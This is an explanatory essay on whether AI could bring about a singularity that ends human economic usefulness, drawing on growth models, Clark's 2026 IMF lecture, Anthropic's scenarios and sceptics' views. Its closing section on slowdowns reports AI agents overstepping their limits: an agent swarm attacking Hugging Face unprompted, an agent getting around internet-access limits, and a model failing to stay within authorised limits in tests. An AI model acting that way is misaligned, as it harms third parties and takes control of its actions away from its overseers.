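# Will AI progress reach a singularity that ends the economic usefulness of human beings?

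## What a singularity would be and what it would take to replace human usefulness

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological progress is too fast for people to follow or control. In most versions, this happens because artificial intelligence (AI) lets machines do the research that produces better machines, so human thinking no longer limits the pace of progress. For decades, the people who discussed the subject were mostly computer scientists and science-fiction writers. Economists later took up the narrower question of whether anyone would still have a reason to pay people for their work.

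The answer depends a good deal on what "singularity" and "replace" mean, and much of the writing on the subject uses both words loosely.

### The history of the word

The earliest known use of the term is in Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* recalls a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster. The changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The words are Ulam's paraphrase, and the passage doesn't mention thinking machines. The sentence just before it is about the chance that humanity might lose interest in science.

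In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers call this loop recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do the research better. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he opened the paper with the claim that human survival depended on building one early.

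Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did the most to spread the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. He described the singularity as the point at which people have to give up their existing models because "a new reality rules", and thought they could no more foresee what lies past it than animals can foresee what people will do. He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. If either of the last two came first, some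 people would be the superhuman intelligences, and human work would hardly disappear from the economy in the way that most discussions assume.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a singularity by extrapolating from his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology improves exponentially. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he put human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He said less about economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, found one quantitative claim, in a January 2001 essay, that the economy could safely grow faster than the 3.5% a year that policymakers then treated as the limit. Growth did not rise lastingly after that. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles I. Jones puts American growth at a stable 2% or so a year over 150 years.

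Economists tend to cite Good, Vinge and Kurzweil together, as Aghion, Jones and Jones do in a chapter on AI and growth, but the three describe different events. Good describes a runaway process with a definite mechanism. Vinge describes a limit on foresight, which concerns the people making predictions as much as the machines. Kurzweil extrapolates a trend to a date. Any of these could happen without the others. For instance, a smooth exponential curve has no special point at which anything breaks, and a runaway process confined to AI research could leave the prices of bread and haircuts quite predictable for years.

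### Two economic versions

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, made the idea testable against growth statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). A 2017 draft under the same title sets out the model in full and defines a singularity as growth whose rate keeps rising without limit. Because that definition doesn't give a date, Nordhaus marks the singularity at the year when economic growth passes 20%. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing more than 30% a year. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 20% it doubles in under four years, and at 30% in a little over two and a half.

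"Unbounded" can mean two things. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish a growth rate that rises forever from one that rises so fast that output becomes infinite in finite time. Nordhaus's equations produce the first, with a growth rate that rises exponentially but is finite in every year.

The writer Calum Chace uses "economic singularity" to mean a different event, the moment when, for every task that a person might do for money, some machine can do it better, faster and more cheaply. His definition does not involve growth. He infers from it that nobody would employ people without a subsidy, though he grants that they would still cook for their families and look after their friends. Many economists dispute that inference.

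Someone can believe in machines like Chace's without expecting the growth Nordhaus describes. Herbert Simon, an economist and computing pioneer, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, but he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thinks these two beliefs are hard to reconcile, because productivity would very likely grow much faster if computers really could do everything.

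### Usefulness, wages and substitutes

Economic usefulness, or economic utility, here means a person's usefulness to others through paid production, though economists ordinarily use "utility" to mean the satisfaction people get from what they consume. Economic usefulness does not measure a person's worth. A retired nurse produces nothing for sale, and a parent at home does a great deal of work that nobody pays for.

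In a competitive market, the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more hour of human work, sets the wage. Suppose a translation agency can bill an extra $35 when a translator works one more hour, and it pays her $30. A rival can offer $32 and still profit, so bidding pushes her pay towards $35. The wage therefore depends on the value of the last hour, which can be very different from the value of all the hours together. Water, for example, is cheap even though nobody can live without it, because the next litre is easy to get.

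The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Compute, the computing capacity that AI runs on, is a form of capital, but in economic models it behaves much as labour does. It is scarce, it has a price, and an hour of it used on one job cannot be used on another.

Labour and machines are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each needs the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, the economy could in principle do without either input, but if it is below one, both are essential, and adding more of the plentiful one achieves less and less. The answer can depend on whether one looks at a single task or the whole economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy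 in which a worker and a machine are perfect substitutes within any single task, so whichever is cheaper does it. The tasks themselves can still be complements, as when a broken pump needs repair and extra translation can't make up for it.

Nordhaus's model combines labour, which grows slowly or not at all, with "information capital", which improves fast. It produces a singularity only if the two are close enough substitutes. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, the slow growth of labour limits production, and growth in output per person falls towards zero however good computers become. Above one, production shifts towards information capital, and because the economy can use its output to make more of that capital, growth keeps rising. In one simulation, he held the workforce constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth became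 extremely rapid after about 70 years, and capital's share of income rose towards 100%.

Wages did not collapse, however. In year 80 of the simulation they were growing at 200% a year. In the standard formula with an elasticity of 1.25, the wage rises with output per worker to the power of 1/1.25, or 0.8. If output per worker grows 100-fold, the wage rises only about 40-fold, so labour's share of income falls by a factor of 2.5, say from 60% to 24%. As output per worker grows without limit, labour's share approaches zero even though the wage keeps rising.

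Nordhaus also looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American data that ended around 2015. Of six tests, four were negative or ambiguous. Estimates of the key elasticity were too close to one to be conclusive. Two tests were weakly positive, because capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising. Extending those trends put the singularity a century or more away, and the published article tentatively concludes that it is not near. The data predate the AI systems that people now argue about, so the tests remain more useful than the conclusion.

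### Four thresholds

Machines could "replace human usefulness" in any of four senses, which are worth keeping apart:

- ability: machines can do all paid work;
- cost: they do it for less than people;
- importance: output no longer depends on people;
- livelihood: people cannot live on what their work earns.

Chace's definition covers ability and cost. Nordhaus comes closest to addressing importance when he calls people "economically superfluous", meaning they make no difference to economic performance. Vinge was thinking of livelihood, or something close to it, when he expected "true technological unemployment" as a symptom of the approaching singularity, with an ever smaller elite doing the productive work.

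Even artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of several AI developers, might not be able to do all the work people are paid for. The term usually means AI that can do all or nearly all the cognitive work people do, which leaves out physical work such as plumbing. The range of paid work also keeps growing as people invent new things to do for one another. Nordhaus describes a race between machines taking over old tasks and innovation creating new ones, but adds that sufficiently intelligent machines would win it because they would also take over the job of automating tasks.

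Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour, and a machine that produces the same number of pages at the same quality costs $60 an hour to run. The machine has crossed only the ability threshold for translation, and the translator keeps her work because she costs less. Farboodi and colleagues find the same pattern across a whole economy, where people keep a long tail of tasks even though machines could do them, because compute is too expensive relative to what the machines produce with it. If the machine's running cost falls to $3 an hour, it also crosses the cost threshold, and clients who care only about the pages will not pay a person more than $3 for an hour's worth of them.

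We can't tell from either price whether the economy still needs people. A firm that exports pumps can now translate its manuals for a tenth of the old cost, but it still needs someone to install the pumps. If only people can install them, output depends on people as much as before, and perhaps more visibly, because cheaper manuals may bring in more orders than the installers can handle. Even if machines could also install pumps, there might be too few machines to do all the work people want done, and an extra hour of human labour would then still add to output.

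Dependence on human workers can also end abruptly. In Nordhaus's example of an aircraft, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite. The supply of pilots then no longer limits the number of flights. The labour share is a surprisingly poor guide to how close such a change is. In the formula above, when labour's share has already fallen to 24%, removing every worker but keeping the machines would still cut output by about three quarters. The loss shrinks to about 5% only when the share is down to 1%.

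The two prices also don't determine whether the translator can earn a living. She could keep translating and charge $3, which would not cover her rent unless rents fell a long way. Or she could retrain and install pumps. Her pay would then depend on how much value one more installer adds, how many other former translators make the same move, and whether the machines are more valuable in other uses. This last factor reflects the principle of comparative advantage, which can make trade worthwhile even for someone who is worse at everything. Dividends or a state benefit might keep her comfortable, but the livelihood threshold counts only earnings from work.

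People's importance to production doesn't determine how well they are paid. In Nordhaus's simulation, people cease to matter to output while their pay soars. The reverse can also happen, as with water, if people in general remain essential but each additional worker is worth little. Explosive growth alone doesn't settle what happens to pay either. Farboodi and colleagues also find explosive growth once their model lets capital accumulate, but long-run wages stagnate because machines take over workers' tasks, which cancels what workers gain from higher productivity. Stagnant wages may still be enough to live on.

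### Five views

Some AI developers believe that a singularity has already begun and will end the need for human work. Sceptics of the technology expect progress to slow before machines match people. Some economists think people will stay employed, possibly at good wages, even after economic growth stops depending on them. Others, including Jones, think "weak links", the hard tasks that hold back everything around them, would slow the acceleration and keep human work scarce. Still others expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier technologies did, with people moving into new work as old work disappears.

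## The case that a singularity has begun and will end the need for human work

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He was giving the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The text is in *Import AI 477*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2026).

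A listener could easily have gone home thinking that Clark had announced the end of human work. He hadn't. Getting from a singularity to that conclusion takes a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems already do much of the research that produces AI.
2. Better systems make that research faster, so improvement feeds on itself.
3. The same systems can do other cognitive work, and anyone with enough compute can copy them at will.
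4. Robots extend this to physical work.
5. Human work therefore stops being scarce, and nobody has much reason to pay for it.

Clark told the IMF that AI is "contributing to its own development", and that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. In *Import AI 482*, he writes that AI systems can't build themselves until they can improve the software that trains and runs them. He points to Chinese researchers who built a test of how well AI can speed up code on Huawei's chips.

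In an announcement that Clark quotes, Mirendil, a startup that uses AI to do AI research, argues that each gain in a model's skill at AI research cuts the cost and time of producing its successor. One Mirendil researcher trained a decent coding model in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute, but the company doesn't think it has reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. Clark also places that in the future and, if pressed, names 2028, according to Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark AI or democracy*. So the singularity has begun, as Clark uses the term, even though the self-improvement that Good expected to cause one hasn't.

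Clark says that what happened to coding has begun to happen to robotics, though his examples are of AI operating laboratory equipment. He doesn't say that human work will lose its value. Anthropic (2026) came closer in its June economic policy framework, where it warned that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" if capabilities keep advancing. Calum Chace, who coined "economic singularity", does conclude that human work will lose its value, but his argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

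### What Clark counts as evidence

Clark quotes Vinge and uses "singularity" in its usual sense of progress too fast for people to keep up with. A Reuters account, relayed in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), describes AI development outpacing human control, which is a stronger claim than Clark makes in his text.

Most of Clark's evidence is scientific work that AI did in 2026. AI systems proposed solutions to old mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and often supplied the core insight. Biologists used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates. Clark is most struck that a single general model did the work in most of these cases. He also cites steep rises in test scores, such as from 2% to 94% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

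His best story is about TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that physicists around the world compiled. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, first scored in the high eighties. When the organisers looked into its apparent mistakes, it firmly rejected the experts' answers, and in several cases the experts then found subtle errors in their own calculations. After the corrections, Astra had 49 of the 50 right. The corrections are hard to dismiss as evidence of the model's ability. The score may slightly overstate that ability, because the organisers looked for errors where Astra disagreed with the experts and would have had no reason to check an answer if both had made the same mistake.

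Clark emphasizes science because he thinks breakthroughs require creativity, which he calls one of the last frontiers of AI capability. He expects a system creative enough for frontier science to be able to handle many other fields, including AI research. The physics problems test only part of that creativity, since people chose the questions and already had answers to compare against.

Clark's evidence also doesn't quite match his claim. He defines the singularity by the pace of progress, but he gives no measure of science as a whole speeding up. His examples show that AI can do more of the work, but on pace he says only that "we should expect" science to speed up in the coming years. He describes the achievements of 2026 as "the first signs" that AI may be capable of frontier science.

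### Copying an expert

Clark opened the lecture by saying that he is one human being and that it took him almost 40 years to build the experience to give it. Later he asked what would change if he could instantly create hundreds or thousands of copies of himself and put them to work under his supervision.

Training even a small group of human researchers in a new area can take 10 or 15 years and millions of dollars, whereas copies of an AI system need only computing capacity. Clark cites a UNESCO estimate of about 10 million scientists worldwide and imagines each directing 100 or 1,000 virtual scientists, for a total of one billion or ten billion. If good ideas have become harder to find, as he and many economists think, adding that many researchers could matter a great deal even if most contributed little.

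Clark concludes that every human scientist "will become more important and more powerful". This holds as long as only people can direct the copies. Suppose a chemist directs 100 copies, each of which produces $50 of useful work an hour and costs $10 an hour to run. Her direction is then worth up to $4,000 an hour. If one more copy could direct the others equally well, nobody would need to pay her more than $10 an hour. Clark gives no reason why supervision should be harder to copy than the rest of an expert's skill.

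Clark suggests that people may keep some work by choice. He wants the strictest human oversight of biological research, and says AI developers will have to decide how much oversight to apply to research that AI does on AI. A physics student in Tokyo told him that AI could already begin to do many experiments, and Clark said he didn't know which ones a person should still spend time on. A rule that a human must approve each experiment would preserve some jobs for as long as the rule lasted, even if machines became better at approving experiments.

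The lecture has little else on employment. Clark's newsletter includes short fiction, and in one story, set in 2035, people design comic robots for children in hospital. Machines in the story could produce the designs, but people are good at working out what children will find funny. He lists "jobs after the singularity" among the story's inspirations. The story shouldn't count as a forecast, but Clark can evidently imagine a singularity after which people still have jobs.

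Clark acknowledges that he has a stake in AI, describing himself as both a narrator of its development and one of the people behind it. He urged governments to build robotic systems and scientific equipment, as he had long urged them to build data centres. All of these would enlarge the market for Anthropic's products. The most quoted number in the lecture also came from Anthropic.

### The $44 trillion economy

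That number was a US GDP of $44 trillion by 2030, under what Clark called "singularity-esque conditions". It comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. Charles I. Jones, the economist associated with weak links, is one of its five authors.

They model the economy as a large collection of tasks. As in the model of Farboodi and colleagues, each task goes to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. AI affects only the cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62% of American workers. Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks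 appear for people.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect, share of all tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI, share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
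| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| US GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
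| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The dollar figures are from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive page that accompanies the paper. Dividing $44.4 trillion by 1.324 gives about $33.5 trillion for the economy without AI. Reuters reports an increase of "almost 50%" because it compares the $44.4 trillion with today's output of just over $30 trillion, and so counts some growth that would happen without AI.

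In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12% of the work, and each use cuts the cost of a task by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Labour accounts for 60% of costs. Multiplying these three figures gives a productivity gain of about 3%. Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from extra capital, because automated work needs machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. If the supply of capital responds less to higher returns (an elasticity of 1 instead of 3), the gain in GDP shrinks from 32% to 21%, and the average wage is 9% lower than without AI instead of nearly 10% higher.

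Faster science contributes almost nothing in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. The money comes from automating existing office work and building more capital, rather than from the new industries and inventions that Clark said a $44 trillion economy would need to have created. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate for science is probably too low, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. The $44 trillion is an estimate of what would follow if AI became as productive as they assume and spread as fast. It can't be evidence that recursive self-improvement will happen, because they build any gains from it into their assumption about how productive AI becomes.

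Their model can't produce a singularity of the kind that Aghion, Jones and Jones describe. Growth in the extreme scenario is 15.4% as a logarithmic rate, or about 16.6% in ordinary terms, which is below Nordhaus's threshold of 20% and Davidson's of 30%.

Even so, the extreme scenario would need a very sudden change. For mid-2026, the economists estimate that AI can affect 14% of tasks and that people use it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of the total. Reaching 30% by the start of 2030 would take a roughly twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. They note that growth of 16.6% a year would make the world 10 times richer in 15 years and 100 times richer in 30. Moll says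 five things would all have to go right, including automation spreading far faster than it has before.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and co-author Peter McCrory told Axios that the scenarios aren't "predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Some economists who read a draft considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment. More than one thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Current economic data can't show which scenario is happening, because the three barely differ until after 2027.

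The results for workers fit less well with the idea that people become useless. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those still in work earn less than they would without AI. Total labour income barely changes, so the owners of capital receive almost the whole gain in GDP. But because tasks are complements, electricians, carers and construction workers are in greater demand than ever, and wages outside the cognitive occupations are a third higher. This result depends on the assumption that robotics does not advance rapidly, which is largely why the economists stop at 2030. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether people would still be economically useful once machines could also do manual work.

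### Chace and the end of the human refuge

In Forbes (2025), Chace replies to two arguments that economists commonly make against lasting technological unemployment. One is that centuries of automation have never caused it. Chace agrees, except in the case of horses, but says that most earlier automation was mechanisation, which replaced muscle, while AI brings cognitive automation, which replaces knowledge work. People whose muscles lost value could still sell their thinking, but it's not obvious what they would sell if their thinking lost value too.

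The other argument is that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed, so when machines take some jobs, growth creates others. Chace accepts this too, but sees no reason why the new jobs must go to people. Machines are quickly getting better at paid work, while people are hardly improving. Unless we stop developing machines, or they hit what he calls a "silicon ceiling", he thinks they will eventually do all paid work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

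"Better" and "faster" follow fairly naturally if machines keep improving. "Cheaper" needs more support than he gives it, since a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person or be more valuable doing other work. The distinction between muscle and mind is a good reason to distrust the historical record, but it doesn't show what the machines will cost.

Chace calls 2040 "a very reasonable possibility" for the economic singularity. He says the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all suggested that it might come this decade. He thinks that is too soon because human inertia slows automation.

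He also expects little warning. As long as some jobs remain that only people can do, he thinks demand will keep almost everyone employed, though they will have to change jobs faster and faster. When machines can do the last of those jobs, he expects an "avalanche" from full employment to full unemployment. If he is right, we can learn little from low unemployment about how close the change is. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, by contrast, unemployment reaches 12% while AI is doing only 30% of the work, because a laid-off office worker can't quickly become an electrician. If the Anthropic economists are right, trouble among office workers should show up well before machines can do everything.

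### From faster science to unneeded people

Clark expects AI to greatly speed up science, but he also says that the world has too few laboratories and too few scientists to oversee the work, and that discovering many new drugs is of little use if only a few can go through trials. If he is right, faster discovery would at first raise the value of whatever is scarce, including the technicians who run experiments and the nurses who look after patients in trials.

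People become unnecessary only if machines also take over those jobs, at lower cost and in sufficient numbers. Clark describes an early move in that direction by Petrichor, a startup building a biology laboratory where an AI system can order an experiment and receive the results without a person relaying them. He compares it to a "lights out" factory, where no people work. But a laboratory is much more orderly than a hospital ward, and Anthropic gives bathing a patient as an example of something AI can't do.

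Neither Clark nor Chace claims that machines have already crossed any of the four thresholds for paid work as a whole. Clark comes closest when he says AI is already more capable and efficient than the vast majority of software engineers, but that claim covers only ability, and perhaps cost, in one occupation. In May 2026 he said at Oxford that AI would "soon be more capable than all of us collectively", as NDTV reported, so he places the general ability threshold in the future. His view that scientists will matter more is at odds with crossing the importance threshold.

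Chace expects machines to cross the ability and cost thresholds together, and people to lose their livelihoods soon after. He thinks poverty is avoidable because machines that do all the work would produce enormous wealth, and he suggests taxing their owners enough to give everyone a generous income. He thinks the tax would be easier to bear if goods became almost free to produce, but he still calls distribution a hard problem.

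## The case that progress slows before machines match people

Chace's forecast makes two exceptions: people might stop developing machines, or the machines might hit a "silicon ceiling". Many people expect one or the other. Some argue that every technology runs into diminishing returns and that AI will too. Others think developers are using the wrong method and will need a new one before machines can match people. Chips and electricity may also run short. In 2026, two of the leading AI companies began to slow down on purpose.

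A slowdown would keep people economically useful only if progress stalled below human ability. A machine that stopped improving just above that level would still cross the ability threshold.

### Diminishing returns

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, observe that technologies tend to improve along an S-curve, accelerating for a while and then leveling off. Theodore Modis accuses Kurzweil of mistaking such a curve for an exponential. In 2021 Modis wrote that the exponential trend implied five breakthroughs on the scale of the transistor or the internet in the previous 20 years, and that there had been none. His count depends a good deal on what counts as a breakthrough, and he was writing before ChatGPT was released.

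The logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, shows why it is hard to forecast from this pattern. A technology at level x with a ceiling of L grows at a rate of r(1 − x/L), where r is its growth rate without a ceiling. If human ability is 100, a technology that will stall at 80 grows at 90% of r when it reaches 8, while one that will reach 8,000 grows at 99.9% of r at the same level. That gap would be easy to miss in noisy data. At 40, the first has slowed to half of r and the second has barely slowed. Growth should therefore slow noticeably before a stall below human level, but perhaps not until the technology is well on its way to its ceiling.

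There was little sign of that warning in late 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has an interest in its models looking powerful, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

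One S-curve can also follow another. Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over when an old one nears its limit, and computing has often worked that way. When heat stopped engineers from running processors much faster, they used several processors side by side. But past successes don't guarantee that engineers will always find a replacement.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) that exponential growth always runs into physical limits because it uses up exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time. He also expects machines "more 'intelligent' than humans", possibly soon, though people often cite him as a sceptic. The limit he describes would prevent runaway growth, but it would take effect only after machines had surpassed people, so it wouldn't protect a translator's job.

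Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, told IEEE Spectrum that evolution had given people much more than intellect, including the use of their hands, and that he couldn't see machines closing the whole gap even if they became intellectually superior. He admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way. If he is right, people would keep physical work for a long time but might lose office work.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in 2011 that science faces a "complexity brake", meaning that the more researchers learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that understanding the brain well enough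 by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was thinking of brain scanning, and developers took a different route, but his general point has held up well. They built today's systems by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain, and they still understand these systems poorly. Amodei wants more time partly to work out what happens inside the models.

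Allen's brake could still slow AI research itself. Jonathan Huebner, another sceptic, found that patents per thousand technical workers peaked in the second half of the 19th century and have fallen since. But patents are a crude measure of invention, and total output can keep growing if the number of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder. Clark expects copies of AI systems to make that possible.

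### Doubts about language models

A flaw in the current method might explain why AI would level off below people, which the S-curve doesn't. Most leading systems are built around language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. If prediction leaves out something people have, more text and computing power may not supply it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. He argues that text contains too little of what people and animals learn by watching and handling things. Toddlers, for example, know that a cup pushed off a table will fall, well before they can describe it. LeCun wants AI to learn a "world model", which would let it predict the effects of its actions and plan accordingly. He left Meta to build such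 systems, so he evidently thinks human-level AI is possible. If he succeeds, people will face the same competition from machines, but at a different date and from a different kind of AI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more concerned with reliability. Language models can solve very hard problems and then invent a fact or fail at an easy task, and it is hard to predict which they will do. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that corrected the physicists, was AGI.

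Small error rates matter a lot in long jobs. Suppose a job has 50 steps, any mistake spoils it, and nobody checks along the way. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only about 60% of these jobs correctly. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 95% correctly. An employer who can't tell the good results from the bad ones needs a person to check them all.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, saw this problem with self-driving cars. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that each extra "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He put AGI about a decade away, partly because the systems of the time couldn't keep learning from experience as an employee does. Although this made him a sceptic by Silicon Valley's standards, his estimate of about 2035 is still some five years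 earlier than the date Chace considers reasonable for the end of paid human work.

Critics of AI have often correctly identified what a method lacked but misjudged how long the gap would last. In a 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing machines for consciousness by asking them to describe a picture concisely, and wrote that no program came close. Ordinary chatbots now do this routinely, whether or not they are conscious. Douglas Hofstadter, who studied how minds work, doubted that a singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, but changed his mind substantially after ChatGPT came out.

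Some of the old tests remain difficult. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in that issue that a true AGI would need four abilities: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought this might take 10 years or 100. Machines have since progressed far more in language than in manual dexterity.

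This record doesn't refute LeCun, since models could pass many separate tests and still lack some general ability. But developers no longer rely only on predicting text, the method he criticises. They also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they connect them to other software. LeCun could be right that predicting text isn't enough and still be wrong about the delay, because companies can keep adding to language models until that term no longer fits.

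### Chips, electricity and customers

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He argues that much recent progress came from trial-and-error training and from letting models reason for longer before they answer, both of which used little compute at first. A company that uses 1% of its compute on a technique can easily increase that tenfold, but once the technique takes half the compute, another tenfold increase means buying far more chips.

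Those chips may be hard to get. SK Hynix, one of the three main producers of the fast memory that AI processors need, expects a memory shortage to last through 2030. An AI processor with too little memory spends much of its time waiting for data, and new memory factories take years to build. The forecast deserves some caution, because customers who expect a long shortage sign bigger contracts with SK Hynix at higher prices.

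Electricity is a harder limit to dispute. Suppose an AI data centre uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. With equally efficient chips, a centre with 100 times the computing power would need 100 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average US electricity use. Better chips and software would reduce that, and a company can spread the work over several sites, but power stations and transmission lines would still take longer to build than software.

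Shortages would probably affect the cost threshold more than the ability threshold. A model that can already translate would keep that ability if computer memory became scarce, but it might be too expensive to use. If a shortage kept the model more expensive than a human translator through 2030, the translator would have several more years of work, unless more efficient software lowered the model's price anyway.

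The technology writer Martin Ford has suggested that AI progress might also slow for lack of customers. Machines could take over most routine jobs well before they were capable enough for a singularity. The resulting mass unemployment would reduce consumer spending, and companies would lose their reason to invest in better machines. But spending depends on total income, not only on the number of people in work. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, labour income holds steady and investment booms despite high unemployment.

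### Slowing down on purpose

Until 2026, calls for a deliberate slowdown came mostly from outside AI companies. In July of that year, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. It restarted its largest planned run ten days after the announcement.

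OpenAI paused again in September. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The pause followed several security failures, including one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. By the end of November it was unclear whether the pause was still in effect, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal.

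Amodei drew on these interruptions to make a general proposal in his September essay. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies first. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and a final agreement would include authoritarian governments. He stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

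The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposed slowdown. Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Amodei won't accept a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Unless China joins in, the slowdown he proposes can therefore last only as long as the American lead.

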